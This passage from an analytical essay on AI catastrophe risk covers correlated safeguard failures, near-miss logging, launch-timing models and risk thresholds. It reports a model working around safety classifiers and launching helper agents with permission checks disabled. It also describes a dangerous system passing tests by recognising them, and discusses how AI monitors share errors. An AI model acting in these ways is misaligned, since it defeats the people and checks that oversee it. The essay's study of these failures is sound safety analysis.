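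Thomas (2024), in *Dispelling the Anthropic Shadow*, accepts the arithmetic but rejects the conclusion, because survival is itself evidence. For example, life might survive eleven periods and find one eruption in its past. The chance of an eruption in each period could be one in two (a violent world) or one in eleven (a quiet world). Life is about 280 times likelier to last eleven periods in the quiet world. Survivors in the violent world are about four times likelier to find exactly one eruption, since most survivors in the quiet world would find none. Combined, these two ratios favour the quiet world by about 72 to 1. One head in eleven coin tosses would favour a one-in-eleven chance of heads over a one-in-two chance by the same ratio, even though nobody's survival depends on the tosses.

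Thomas adds a Martian who would have existed whatever happened on Earth. She studies the same geological record and concludes that eruptions are rare. A human with the same information has no good reason to disagree, even though only the Martian could have observed a lifeless Earth.

The dispute is about whether people may count their own survival as evidence or must take it as given. Thomas has the better case, because leaving out a known fact is a strange way to correct an estimate. *Against Anthropic Shadow*, a forum post, reaches the same conclusion, though its author says they are extremely uncertain.

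Ordinary survivorship bias remains a problem, as another of Thomas's examples shows. If a researcher seeks out ten centenarians who eat a Mediterranean diet, their long lives are little evidence for the diet. If the researcher had chosen ten young people at random and all of them had reached 100, the evidence would be good. A developer's record is like the random group only if it includes every model the developer trained, not just those that behaved well enough to release.

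Even if Thomas is right, how much we can learn from a safe record depends on the model behind the calculation, which must still account for rising capability, new kinds of system and delayed harm. The selection effect also shrinks as events become less deadly, and disappears for events that everyone survives. Both sides can therefore learn from accidents that fell short of catastrophe.

### Safeguards that fail together

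A shared cause makes risky steps, or safeguards, more likely to all succeed or all fail together. This raises the chance of surviving a series of risky steps, because survival requires every step to go well. It also raises the chance of disaster when a developer relies on several safeguards, because disaster then requires every safeguard to fail.

Suppose refusal training, a classifier and human monitoring each miss 10 percent of attempts to get help with a weapon. If they miss them independently, 0.1 percent of attempts get past all three. But if 5 percent of attempts get past all three for a shared reason, such as a coded way of asking that none of them can recognise, the total is at least fifty times as high. Testing each layer separately would not reveal this, because each could still miss exactly 10 percent. Adding a fourth layer with the same weakness would barely help, whereas halving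 the share of attempts that exploit the weakness would nearly halve the total that get through.

Dung and Mai do the same calculation for ten layers that each fail 10 percent of the time. All ten fail together once in ten billion cases if they are independent, and in 10 percent of cases if they are perfectly correlated. To see which end of that range is more realistic, they compare seven alignment techniques against seven conditions that might defeat them, such as a model that pretends to share its developers' goals or one that behaves differently outside training. Three techniques that are easy to use with current models share almost all their weaknesses. Six of the seven could fail if a model carried the wrong lessons from its training into new situations. The analysis, which Dung and Mai call exploratory, rests on argument rather than experiments, but it gives developers little reason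 to treat their current methods as independent and multiply the failure rates.

One recommendation is to prioritize techniques that fail under different conditions, even if they are individually less reliable. Suppose one safeguard fails 10 percent of the time. If a second safeguard fails 5 percent of the time, but only in cases where the first also fails, both fail in 5 percent of all cases. If the second instead fails 20 percent of the time, independently of the first, both fail in 2 percent of cases.

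Experiments show that independence is hard to achieve when AI models check other models' work. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) found that a panel of nine AI judges was worth only about two independent votes. All nine were wrong on 51 items (5.1 percent), when fewer than one would be expected if their errors were independent. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) describes a similar danger in software development. If related models write, review and test code, a flaw that they all tend to miss can pass through all three stages.

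Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, give a formula for the simplest case, in which two checkers judge the same false claim. If their error rates are p₁ and p₂ and the correlation between their errors is ρ, both accept the claim with probability

p₁p₂ + ρ√(p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂))

Two checkers with error rates of 10 and 5 percent will both fail 0.5 percent of the time if their errors are independent, and up to 5 percent of the time if they are not. Gorbett and colleagues measured a correlation of about 0.25 between the written verdicts of the models they tested. At those error rates, that correlation would mean a joint failure rate of 2.1 percent, about four times the rate for independent checkers.

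Using models from different families did little good. In one set of tests based on the models' internal activity, it cut the correlation from 0.36 to 0.26, but the share of false claims that both checkers accepted fell only from 9.8 to 8.9 percent. With another way of reading the activity, that share rose slightly. The accuracy of each checker mattered more. Dung and Mai compare different kinds of technique, so this doesn't refute them, but using a second model from another company is a poor substitute for what they recommend. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) also found that errors are more correlated among accurate models, so the best checkers may be the least independent.

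Developers can detect some shared errors without knowing the right answers. Gorbett and colleagues asked models to judge pairs of opposite claims, such as "61 is larger than 72" and "61 is smaller than 72." If two models accept both claims, they must share an error. The check misses a shared error if both models accept the false claim and reject the true one, because each model's answers are consistent.

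### Multiplying the right probabilities

In *AI Survival Stories*, Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne apply the layered picture to humanity as a whole. They compare its protections to slices of Swiss cheese, each with holes. Disaster requires all four layers to fail, so humanity survives if scientists never produce extremely powerful AI, if people ban it, if its goals don't lead it to destroy humanity, or if people can reliably detect and disable dangerous systems.

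The chance that all four layers fail is the probability that the first fails, multiplied by the probability that each later layer fails given that the earlier ones have failed. If each of these four probabilities is 50 percent, the risk is 6.25 percent. If each is 90 percent, the risk is about 66 percent, and if each is 10 percent, it is one in ten thousand.

This multiplication is correct however strongly the layers depend on one another, provided that each later probability is conditional on the earlier failures. In the example with three safeguards, the first fails 10 percent of the time. Once it has failed, the shared cause is probably present, so the second fails about 53 percent of the time. If both have failed, the third fails about 95 percent of the time. Multiplying these gives the correct 5 percent chance that all three fail, whereas using 10 percent for each would give 0.1 percent.

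Conditional estimates are harder to make for whole societies. If countries fail to ban dangerous AI because they are competing, the same competition may lead them to neglect oversight. A forecaster who assumes calmer conditions when judging oversight will underestimate the risk.

Assuming independence leads to underestimating the chance of survival when the assumption is applied to steps, and the chance of disaster when it is applied to layers. Yudkowsky's *The Multiple Stage Fallacy* describes the general mistake behind the second error, in which someone lists many stages on the way to an outcome, gives each a moderate probability, and multiplies them to get a very small number. In 2015 the forecaster Nate Silver gave Donald Trump a 50 percent chance of clearing each of six hurdles to the Republican nomination, which put his overall chance at 2 percent. After Trump had cleared four of them,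 Silver's method implied a 25 percent chance of clearing the last two, but prediction markets put it at 74 percent.

Yudkowsky mainly complains that people don't revise the later probabilities enough. A candidate who has cleared four hurdles is probably stronger than the forecaster thought. People also overlook other routes to the same outcome, and they avoid probabilities near 0 or 1. If an outcome has a 90 percent chance and requires ten stages, each stage needs a conditional probability of about 99 percent. A forecaster who stops at 80 percent for each stage, because going higher feels immodest, would put the outcome at about 11 percent.

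Commenters on the essay replied that good forecasters often break questions into stages, and that calling the practice a fallacy lets critics dismiss an estimate without finding the error. They are right that the arithmetic is sound. The label is useful only as a reminder to check for a wrong conditional probability or a missing route. In Cappelen and colleagues' model, for example, a fifth way to survive would make their risk estimate too high, and a cause shared between layers could make it too low.

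### Recording near misses

After each step, a developer should record near misses as well as whether it survived. The physicist Richard Feynman made this point about the space shuttle in 1986, as a member of the presidential commission on the Challenger accident. On earlier flights, hot gas had eroded seals in the booster rockets without causing a disaster, and managers took those flights as evidence of safety. Feynman compared this to taking comfort from surviving the first shot in Russian roulette. He regarded the erosion as a warning, because the design did not allow for it and nobody understood it.

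The beta rule can account for near misses. Suppose one near miss in ten would turn into a catastrophe, and the developer starts with a = 1 and b = 9 for the rate of near misses. Ten steps without a near miss lower the estimated rate to 5 percent and the risk of catastrophe at the next step to 0.5 percent. Ten steps with three near misses raise the estimated rate to 20 percent and the risk to 2 percent. A log that recorded only survival would be identical in both cases. The one-in-ten figure is the weak point, because the developer has to estimate it from how close each event came to catastrophe and what stopped it.

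Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for its Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 models records several such events. Internal monitoring caught Mythos 5.1 working around safety classifiers and, very rarely, launching helper agents with their permission checks turned off. These cases made up fewer than 0.01 percent of monitored outputs. Anthropic also raised its rating of catastrophic alignment risk from "very low" to "low", citing uncertainty after the hacking incidents during tests that summer. Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) reports that the company still was not slowing development broadly.

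A count of near misses means little without knowing how often one could have happened and how thoroughly people looked. Better monitoring can make a safer system look worse by catching more near misses, and reported incidents may fall only because the model has become harder to monitor. Anthropic found that Mythos 5.1 was among its most capable models at completing hidden tasks without detection, and took this as weak evidence of that problem. For the investigation of the summer's incidents, Anthropic agreed to give METR transcripts from outside the period when they occurred, so that investigators could look beyond the known failures.

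The entry for each step should therefore state what the model could do, who had access to it, how long the developer has watched for delayed harm, and whether the assessors relied on a related model. For every near miss, it should name each safeguard that failed and why, because two safeguards failing on the same attempt is evidence of how often they fail together, which testing them separately cannot provide. When the developer discovers a fault, as with the classifier gap, it should also reopen old entries and recalculate the next step's risk without the successes it had wrongly counted.

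## Models of when waiting is worth its cost

A developer that has estimated the risk of its next model can build it now or wait and build it later at lower risk. Waiting helps only if something improves in the meantime, and the models already in use remain dangerous while everyone waits.

State hazard accumulates with every month that a model is in use, while step hazard depends only on how far capability advances, however long that takes. Suppose a developer goes through five generations of models and uses each for six months. Every month of use adds a state hazard of 0.002, and every new generation adds a step hazard of 0.01. Over the 30 months, use adds 0.06 and the steps add 0.05, for a total hazard of 0.11, or about a 10 percent chance of catastrophe.

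If the developer spends twelve months on each generation instead, the state part doubles to 0.12 and the step part stays at 0.05, which raises the chance of catastrophe to 16 percent. Safety work would have to cut both hazards by about 35 percent to offset the slower pace. If it halved them, the chance would fall to 8 percent. Similarly, a complete pause stops the step hazard while it lasts, but the state hazard continues, and the step hazard returns when development resumes.

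### The case for going faster

Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2024) argue in *Existential Risk and Growth* that faster technological progress usually lowers the total risk of humanity destroying itself. In their basic model, the yearly hazard depends only on how advanced technology is. If that hazard never falls towards zero, a catastrophe will eventually happen at any speed. If it does fall, faster progress means fewer years at the dangerous levels of technology. Stagnation is the worst choice in this model because even a small constant hazard eventually leads to catastrophe. They imagine sending the world back to 1924. The yearly hazard may have been lower then, but people would have to live through the nuclear standoffs again, and after enough repetitions one of them would presumably go wrong.

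One argument is that the hazard, the annual risk to humanity's survival, will fall because safety is a luxury that people will pay more for as they get richer. Similarly, the best policy in Jones's model becomes more cautious as consumption grows. In one illustration, the hazard starts at 0.1 percent a year and technology grows by 2 percent a year. A sudden jump equal to ten years of technological progress raises humanity's long-run chance of survival from 65 percent to a little under 66 percent.

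The argument is weaker when only AI speeds up, because the basic result requires every technology and institution that affects the risk to accelerate together. Trammell and Aschenbrenner give a counterexample in which the danger grows with technology while protective tools and policies improve independently. In that case, enough acceleration reduces a positive chance of long-run survival to zero. A company that doubles the pace of AI does not double the pace of legislation or vaccine production, so its situation looks more like the counterexample. The stronger version of the argument also assumes that governments respond optimally to danger, and Trammell and Aschenbrenner acknowledge work arguing that they fall far short.

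The effect of speed on step hazard depends on whether rushing makes each step riskier. Suppose the hazard per month is proportional to speed raised to a power ζ. Doubling the speed halves the number of months, so the total step hazard changes by a factor of 2^(ζ − 1). With ζ = 1, each experiment carries the same risk at any speed, so the total doesn't change. With ζ = 2, doubling the speed doubles the total, perhaps because staff have less time to examine one model before the next arrives.

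The revised *Existential Risk and Growth* (2025) concludes that the growth rate with the lowest risk is typically positive and may be high. A passage quoted in 2PM's *Strategy* (2026) adds that this rate can be finite if rushing makes steps riskier, but stays above zero as long as there is any state risk. This is a good argument against stopping technology permanently, but it does little to settle whether one company should delay one model by a year.

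### A rule for timing a launch

A simpler model compares the two kinds of danger for a single decision. Suppose people can launch a superintelligence, an AI far more capable than any human, and that a successful launch removes the background danger they now live with. Let m be the yearly hazard of dying before the launch, and r the probability that the launch kills everyone. Safety work reduces r at a rate s, so r = r₀e^(−st) after t years. The chance of living to see the launch and surviving it is

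e^(−mt)(1 − r)

Each additional moment of waiting has a cost of m(1 − r), the chance of dying before a launch that would have gone well. It has a benefit of sr, the reduction in launch risk. Waiting is worthwhile as long as the benefit is larger, and the two are equal when

r* = m/(m + s)

In one example, the annual death rate m is 2.5 percent, which corresponds to an average of 40 remaining years of life. The risk from a launch falls at a continuously compounded rate s of 50 percent a year, or about 39 percent over a full year. Waiting is then worthwhile until the risk falls to r*, about 4.8 percent. If a launch today would carry a 20 percent risk, reaching that level takes ln(0.20/0.048)/0.5, or about 2.9 years. The wait raises the overall chance of survival from 80 to 89 percent, even after counting deaths during the wait.

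With the same background hazard, other rates of safety progress give these results:

| Safety progress, s | Launch risk worth accepting, r* | Wait if the risk starts at 20% | Wait if the risk starts at 80% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% a year | 20% | None | 13.9 years |
| 30% a year | 7.7% | 3.2 years | 7.8 years |
| 50% a year | 4.8% | 2.9 years | 5.6 years |
| 200% a year | 1.2% | 1.4 years | 2.1 years |

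The optimal wait is short when safety progress is very fast, because the work is soon done. It can also be short when progress is slow, because people die during the wait while safety barely improves. If progress is 10 percent a year, waiting longer would not improve on a launch with a one in five chance of killing everyone, by this standard.

The rule matches a model that Damon Binder published in 2021. Bostrom's *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026) summarises Binder's result that the best time to launch is when the proportional rate of safety improvement equals the background hazard. The chance of a successful launch, 1 − r, grows at a proportional rate of sr/(1 − r). Setting that rate equal to the hazard m and solving for r gives m/(m + s) again.

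Binder's background hazard, however, is the risk of human extinction, which is much lower than the risk of any one person dying. If that risk is 0.1 percent a year, as in Trammell and Aschenbrenner's illustration, and s stays at 50 percent, r* falls from 5 percent to 0.2 percent. For a starting risk of 20 percent, the wait grows from 2.9 years to 9.2 years. These results therefore depend more on whether m measures individual deaths or human extinction than on most of the technical assumptions.

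### Surgery instead of Russian roulette

Bostrom counts individual deaths. About 170,000 people die every day, and a superintelligence might be able to cure disease and reverse ageing. He therefore compares developing superintelligence to a dangerous operation for a patient with severe heart disease, rather than to Russian roulette. Without surgery, the patient has a small but growing chance of dying each day. The operation could kill them at once, but if it succeeds they gain many healthy years.

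One of Bostrom's models compares launching now with never launching. People alive today have about 40 years left on average. If a successful launch kept everyone's death rate at that of a healthy 20-year-old, they could expect about 1,400 more years. Launching would then raise life expectancy if (1 − r) × 1,400 is more than 40, where r is the risk that the launch kills everyone. This holds for any risk below about 97 percent. If success added only 20 years, the limit would be 33 percent.

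The 97 percent limit assumes that waiting is impossible, so it is not the level of risk at which a developer who can wait should launch. If people can wait, the best launch risk in Bostrom's model is (m − m₁)/(m + s), where m₁ is the death rate after a successful launch. With the numbers from the earlier example, this is 4.6 percent. Increasing the lifespan after a successful launch from 1,400 years to a million would raise the now-or-never limit above 99.99 percent, but the best launch risk only to 4.8 percent.

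Other refinements also change the wait less than one might expect. Valuing each year 3 percent less than the one before lengthens the example's wait from 2.9 to 3.0 years. If life after the launch is also twice as good, the wait falls to 2.1 years. Bostrom also models diminishing returns to longer life, which makes people more cautious but doesn't change the general pattern.

Safety progress probably won't be steady, though. Until the final system exists, researchers have to work on its weaker predecessors. Once they have the system itself, Bostrom expects weeks or months of very rapid progress, then about a year of fast progress, several years of moderate progress and a long period of little improvement. In most of the scenarios, the best plan includes a pause of months or a few years after the system becomes available. In many, it is also better to reach that point sooner, because the most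 productive safety research can only begin then. Bostrom calls this approach "swift to harbor, slow to berth".

The timing rule gives the same result on a small scale. Suppose the risk is 20 percent when the system is ready, and s is 200 percent a year for the next six months, which cuts the risk to 7.4 percent. If s then drops to 10 percent a year, the threshold r* rises to 20 percent and the system should be launched immediately. If s drops only to 50 percent a year, it is worth waiting about ten more months. The pause should therefore end once safety research slows enough, even if the remaining risk is still uncomfortable. That conclusion depends heavily on the assumed burst of early progress, which is a plausible guess about systems that nobody has built.

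### Letting tests decide

Bostrom also considers a version in which people don't know the launch risk, unlike in the models so far. When the system first becomes available, its risk is equally likely to be 1, 5, 20, 50, 80, 95 or 99 percent. Safety work lowers the true risk, and researchers run a test each time it has fallen by another 20 percent. The system fails each test with a probability equal to its current risk.

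By the time of the first test, the average risk estimate has fallen from 50 percent to 40. A pass lowers it to about 24 percent and a failure raises it to 64. Repeated passes soon rule out the worst systems, but such tests rarely distinguish a 10 percent risk from a 20 percent one.

The best plan is then a rule for responding to test results, with no launch date fixed in advance. Under this rule, developers launch a system early, often within a year or two, if it keeps passing its tests, and wait longer if it keeps failing. Bostrom adds that the tests are useful only if the people in charge are willing and able to act on the results. The model also assumes that dangerous systems fail more often than safe ones. A dangerous system that recognised the test and behaved well during it would pass every time, and people would wrongly become more confident that it was safe.

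### Counting only the living

All of Bostrom's models count only people alive today, so extinction is no worse in them than the deaths of everyone now living. Bostrom acknowledges this restriction, leaves other perspectives for later work, and says the analysis doesn't support any particular policy by itself.

Even people alive today would disagree about when to launch. With a starting risk of 20 percent and s at 50 percent, someone with ten years left to live would want to wait about four months, and someone with 60 years left, more than three and a half years. Bostrom argues that giving extra weight to the worst-off would favour an earlier launch, because the old, the sick and the poor have less to lose and more to gain.

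Häggström's *Full speed ahead!* objects that most people's preferences look nothing like this. If asked what chance of an AI catastrophe in 2030 they would accept in exchange for a thousand-year life, people would probably think the question was mad rather than answer 20 percent or even 1 percent. Many also care about what happens after they die. Häggström wants collective consent to such risks and finds it troubling that Bostrom never mentions the need for it.

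In the forum discussion of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Jan Kulveit made the related criticism that the doctor in the surgery analogy asks what the patient wants, while the planner in Bostrom's calculation chooses the date by adding up years of life. Bostrom answered that the stance was only one part of a reasonable view, and that governments come closer to serving their current citizens than to weighing all possible future people equally. Governments may behave that way, but this doesn't show that voters would be indifferent to extinction if everyone alive got a good enough deal first.

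Another commenter reran Bostrom's basic model with a fairly modest concern for the future added, assuming that people would give up 10 percent of their life expectancy for the sake of all future generations, and found the results very sensitive to this change. In the example with a 20 percent starting risk, the wait grows from about 3 years to about 9, and the launch risk falls from 5 percent to 0.2 percent.

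One objection applies even if only the living count. Bostrom's calculation, like Jones's, treats a given chance that everyone dies as equivalent to the certain death of the same share of people, which has an implication very few people would accept. As a commenter pointed out, the calculation would justify killing 97 percent of humanity so that the other 3 percent could live for 1,400 years, because the average would rise from 40 years to 42.

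Several commenters also asked why superintelligence should be the only way to live longer. Bostrom agreed that progress in longevity medicine would justify waiting longer. If people could foresee medicine cutting age-related decline by 90 percent within five years, for example, the best launch date might be 50 years away. But the paper treats such a breakthrough as a separate scenario and doesn't estimate its likelihood, which makes the harm from waiting look more certain than it is.

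### A speed limit that adapts

Bostrom's planner chooses the date for everyone, but in practice a company usually chooses, and it may know more than the regulator and care less about harm to others. *Technology Speed Limits* (Koh and Sanguanmoo, 2026) studies what a regulator should do in that situation. In its model, a technology is either beneficial or harmful. People can learn which it is by scaling it up, at the risk of irreversible harm, or by waiting for evidence, which delays any benefits.

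An adaptive speed limit is a cap on how far a company may scale the technology by each date. The regulator bases the cap on what it would do if it controlled the technology itself with the information it has, and revises the cap as new evidence comes in. For example, it might allow a model to have 10,000 users this year and a million next year if no serious problems appear. Below the cap, the company can choose any scale without penalty.

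Koh and Sanguanmoo prove that no rule in a broad class, which includes taxes, has a better worst case than the cap. If the company knows nothing the regulator doesn't, the regulator can't do better than to carry out its own plan, so no rule can guarantee more than that plan would achieve. If the company has private information and the news is good, it would like to go faster, but the cap holds it to the regulator's plan. It may choose to go slower if the news is bad. Since the company cares less about the harm than society does, anything worrying enough to slow it down is a good reason for society to want it slower too. The cap therefore guarantees at least what the plan would achieve, even when the regulator has no idea what the company knows.

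The second result concerns whether the regulator will stick to its rule. A rule is time-consistent if, whatever has happened so far, the regulator never finds a replacement that would do at least as well in every case and better in some. For instance, a regulator could combine the cap with a charge that the company pays only if it stays below the cap, and still have the same worst-case guarantee at the outset. Later, the regulator would want to drop the charge because it discourages the company from stopping early when it has learned something worrying. Koh and Sanguanmoo show that, if the technology has a finite number of levels, the adaptive speed limit is the only time-consistent rule with the best worst-case guarantee. Companies can therefore expect the regulator to keep to it without any special promise.

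The theorem gives the form of the rule but not the speed. A regulator that underestimates the danger will set the cap too high, and the company may have no reason to stay below it. The model also has only one company, so it omits the competition that is central to models of racing developers, and it treats scaling as irreversible. That assumption fits released weights better than hosted models, which a developer can withdraw. The result also holds when waiting makes the technology safer as well as better understood, as long as harms are harder to fix at larger scales.

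### A ceiling and a deadline

Gan models when a regulator can guarantee both that the danger in any month stays below a ceiling and that the delay is short enough to keep a rival from taking the lead.

In the model, an AI lab divides its computing power among customers, capability research and safety research. Computing power doubles every six months. At full speed, the lab again gets through the takeoff in 18 months. Safety research builds up a stock of knowledge, S, which protects every later model:

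hazard per month = (state hazard + step hazard × speed) × e^(−S)

Adding 0.69 to S halves the hazard. The ceiling is 0.0492 a month for three companies together, or about 1.6 percent each, which is somewhat looser than the proposed cap of 1 percent. The deadline lets each level of capability arrive at most 12 months later than it would at full speed, because the AI Futures Project estimates that a rival would need about a year to catch up.

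Without any protection, the final model's state hazard would be about 57 times the ceiling, and reducing it to the ceiling would take 5.8 halvings. At the productivity Gan uses as the central case, each halving takes about 2.9 months if all computing power goes to safety research, for a total of at least 17.2 months. The 18 months of development and 12 months of permitted delay provide 30 months. But if safety research is less than 0.57 times as productive as in the central case, 30 months are not enough, and no rule can meet both the hazard ceiling and the limit on delay.

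This lower bound is generous because a lab that spends everything on safety never develops the next model. Gan also constructs a workable plan in which the lab puts all its computing power into safety research for the first 12 months, then follows the full-speed path a year late. The lab then has four times as much computing power at the same stage of development than on the full-speed schedule, so capability research needs only an eighth of the total instead of half, and the rest can go to safety. This plan keeps both promises if productivity is at least 0.69 of the central value. Between 0.57 and 0.69, nobody knows whether a workable plan exists.

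At 0.69, the plan leaves an 8 percent chance of catastrophe, compared with 75 percent at full speed in the central case. The risk is this low because the hazard stays far below the ceiling for most of the period. If the hazard stayed at the ceiling for 30 months, the chance would be 77 percent.

This plan leaves customers without any service for 30 months. Over five years they lose only 13 percent of the value they would have received, because full service resumes after the 30 months with much better models. But the plan would be harder to carry out than the five-year figure suggests. Gan assumes that computing power keeps doubling on schedule, and a company with no customers for two and a half years would struggle to pay for it.

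### Early or late

Gan also compares the same pause at different dates. The value of a one-month pause is the knowledge it adds multiplied by the hazard still ahead, minus the hazard of keeping the current model in use. At the start, with the usual 5 percent of computing power going to safety, the pause reduces cumulative hazard by about 0.117 (0.086 × 1.386 − 0.002). The value then falls, and after month 15.9 an extra month of pause increases cumulative hazard, because the current model is already dangerous and little development remains that new knowledge could make safer.

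In Gan's model, a 12-month pause at the start lowers the chance of catastrophe from 75 percent to 15 percent if the lab moves its capability research into safety for the whole pause, and no later start does better. Bostrom advises pausing near the end, but his model makes different assumptions. In its main version, the finished system does no harm until its launch, and research on it is unusually productive. Gan assumes that existing AI systems stay dangerous during the pause and that a month of research is equally productive at every stage. If research instead becomes three times as productive by the end, and only half of early knowledge carries over to the final systems, the best start in Gan's model moves to month 9.2. Pausing then leaves a 27 percent chance of catastrophe, only slightly below the 30 percent for a pause at the start.

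A pause can lower total risk and still leave monthly risk above the ceiling. Under the same altered assumptions, an immediate pause would have to last 35.5 months to keep the risk from every later model below 0.0492 a month, but the deadline allows only 12. With constant productivity and no loss of knowledge, it would have to last 17.2 months. These pauses fail where the 12-month plan succeeds because safety research drops back to its usual 5 percent share when development resumes. Raising the ceiling to 0.15 a month makes a 12-month pause possible under the altered assumptions, but only if it starts between months 13.5 and 15.8. Before that, the lab can't learn enough in a year, and after that it has already exceeded the ceiling.

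### The missing measurement

All of these results depend on how much danger a month of safety research removes, which nobody has measured. Gan's central value comes from the AI Futures Project's judgment that outside safety assessments would lower the risk from 75 percent to about 40 percent. Gan treated those assessments as equivalent to a 12-month pause at the start and calculated that, to produce the same reduction, one month of research at the usual share would have to remove 8.3 percent of all later hazard. That figure therefore rests on a guess, as Gan acknowledges by calling the scenario's numbers judgments rather than estimates.

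If safety research is less productive than this number implies, a regulator that cares most about total deaths would also launch sooner, while one committed to a fixed ceiling would delay the lab longer. The central value is equivalent to an s of about 103 percent a year in the launch model, which justifies waiting about two years when the starting risk is 20 percent and m is 2.5 percent. If research were only a tenth as productive, the wait would shrink to three months, because waiting would reduce the risk much less. In Gan's simulations of a fixed ceiling, a lab that slows down just enough to stay under it finishes 12 months late in the central case, 25 months late at half that productivity and 52 months late at a quarter.

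A regulator could instead fix how the lab divides its computing power. This would make the dates predictable but leave the risk uncertain. One such rule limits capability research to 7.7 percent of computing power and reserves 25 percent for safety. If safety research achieved nothing, this rule would raise the chance of catastrophe by 5.4 percentage points, because the lab would spend longer with dangerous models.

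Better evidence would also reduce the services customers lose to caution. A regulator that can only rule out productivity below 0.69 of the central value has to impose the plan under which customers lose 13 percent of five-year services. If it could rule out anything below the central value itself, the lab could begin with 7.5 months of safety research instead of 12 and keep serving customers afterwards. The loss would fall to 4.1 percent, with about an 8 percent chance of catastrophe if productivity were exactly at the central value.

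## How a tolerable level of risk is chosen

Gan's regulator enforces a limit on monthly danger, but somebody has to set that limit and define the danger it covers. "One percent" could mean the chance that one model causes a thousand deaths this year, or the chance that the whole industry ever causes human extinction.

A usable risk threshold must specify a harm, a probability, a period and the activity it covers. For example, a government could require that the chance of one company's models helping to cause an epidemic that kills at least 1,000 people stay below 1 in 10,000 in any year. Applying the same limit to each month instead would allow about twelve times as much risk over a year. Applying it to each model, rather than to the whole company, would allow a company with six models about six times as much.

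*Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024), by Leonie Koessler, Jonas Schuett and Markus Anderljung, was the first full statement of this idea for frontier AI. Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues draw on it in *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026). Koessler and colleagues preferred risk thresholds in principle because they limit harm directly, but thought risk estimates were too unreliable to settle most decisions. They recommended that companies choose a risk threshold, use it to help set capability thresholds, and then rely mainly on the capability thresholds. They also thought regulators had a better claim than companies to choose the tolerable level of risk.

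A risk threshold can limit expected harm or the probability of a specified disaster. *CENTRY* (2026), a proposal for monitoring AI systems, defines risk as the expected magnitude of harm, with each possible harm weighted by its probability. A limit on expected deaths treats one certain death and a one-in-a-million chance of a million deaths as equal. A limit on the probability of a disaster distinguishes between them, but if a disaster is defined as at least 1,000 deaths, one that kills 1,001 people counts the same as extinction. A regulator can reduce this problem by setting several limits, such as an annual probability of 1 in 10,000 for at least a thousand deaths and 1 in 10 million for at least a million.

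A third type starts from outcomes. *Thresholds for Frontier AI Safety Frameworks*, from the industry body Frontier Model Forum, describes thresholds that list intolerable outcomes and scenarios in which someone uses a model to cause them. Assessors then check whether the model could uniquely enable one of those scenarios and how much risk it adds.

### Limits borrowed from nuclear power and aviation

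Older industries have explicit numerical limits on risk. As Ziosi and colleagues recount, American aviation rules allow failures that would prevent a safe flight and landing at most once in a billion flight-hours. In the British nuclear industry, a risk of death above 1 in 10,000 per plant-year is unacceptable, and one below 1 in a million is broadly acceptable. Between those levels, operators have to make the risk as low as reasonably practicable, which means adding protections until the next one would cost far too much for the amount it reduces the risk.

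These limits do not transfer easily to AI because they depend on the unit of activity. If a billion people each used AI for an hour a day, a limit of one catastrophe per billion hours of use would allow about one catastrophe a day.

The nuclear limit has a similar problem. If a plant exposes 1,000 neighbours to a yearly risk of death of 1 in 10,000 each, the expected toll is one death every ten years. If an AI system exposes eight billion people to the same individual risk, the expected toll is 800,000 deaths a year. If the risk is of extinction, the deaths would all come at once, and nobody would be left to investigate the accident and improve the next design.

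Aviation and nuclear regulators also had accident records and fairly stable technology. A limit borrowed from them is mainly useful as a starting point for an argument. A developer that wants to impose a much higher risk should have to explain which benefit justifies it and why the people exposed should agree to it.

### Costs, benefits and judgment

Cost-benefit analysis seems a more direct way to choose, but the economic models of growth and extinction gave acceptable risks ranging from about 0.001 percent to 93 percent. Ziosi and colleagues add that the method works poorly under deep uncertainty and for harms that nobody can price. Some companies' frameworks still refer to it. Meta's, for instance, assesses benefits alongside risks.

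Robust decision making, an alternative from climate planning, tests each option against many possible futures instead of averaging over them. Suppose a general release would bring 5 units of benefit, a disaster would do 1,000 units of harm, and the chance of disaster is either 0.01 percent or 1 percent. A limited release would bring 3 units of benefit and carry a tenth of the risk. After subtracting expected harm, the general release would yield 4.9 at the lower risk and −5 at the higher, while the limited release would yield about 3 and 2, so only the limited release has a positive expected value in both cases.

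| Option | Net value if the risk is low | Net value if the risk is high | Average if low risk is 90% likely |
|---|---|---|---|
| General release | 4.9 | −5 | 3.9 |
| Limited release | 2.99 | 2 | 2.9 |

General release does better on average. A planner who wants a decent result in both cases would choose limited release, and would not have to defend the 90 percent figure. That planner still has to decide which futures to consider, and including a bad enough one would rule out any release.

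Businesses also use a standard called risk-bearing capacity, the amount an organisation can lose without endangering its stability or long-term goals. This standard is a poor guide for frontier AI. A company with $50 billion to lose would go bankrupt after a $50 billion accident or a $5 trillion one, so the standard gives it no reason to distinguish between them.

Experts can help estimate how likely a harm is, but how much risk people should accept is also a question of values. Ziosi and colleagues cite proposals to ask the public or convene panels of affected groups, which would be a modest version of the collective consent Häggström wants. In American aviation, the regulator sets the acceptable frequency of catastrophic accidents.

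AI companies mostly don't specify how much risk they will tolerate. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray et al., 2025) scored twelve companies' frameworks against practices from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Every company scored below 25 percent on defining its risk tolerance. Many thresholds used words such as "severe" or "acceptable" without any measurable condition. A company that doesn't define its tolerance still sets one through the safeguards it chooses, but outsiders then have trouble seeing what it is or noticing when it loosens.

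### Dividing a budget into steps

Once somebody has chosen a total, the developer has to turn it into limits for individual decisions. If a budget B covers n equal and independent steps, the limit for each is

p = 1 − (1 − B)^(1/n)

A risk budget of 1 percent over ten steps allows about 0.1 percent per step. The shares need not be equal. A developer could allow 0.02 percent for each of nine minor updates and keep 0.82 percent for a new generation of models.

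Dependence between steps matters less here than it did for predicting survival, because the chance that at least one step ends in disaster can never exceed the sum of the separate chances. If the ten limits add up to 1 percent and the developer keeps to each, the total risk is at most 1 percent, even if all ten steps share a hidden flaw. The developer needs an honest estimate for each step that includes the risk from such a flaw.

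A more practical difficulty is that a developer may make more releases than it planned. If it budgets a total risk of 1 percent for ten releases, at 0.1 percent each, and then makes forty, it has taken a risk of about 3.9 percent. To avoid this, it could allow each release half of the remaining budget: 0.5 percent, then 0.25, then 0.125. The total would never exceed 1 percent, but later models would have to meet increasingly strict limits.

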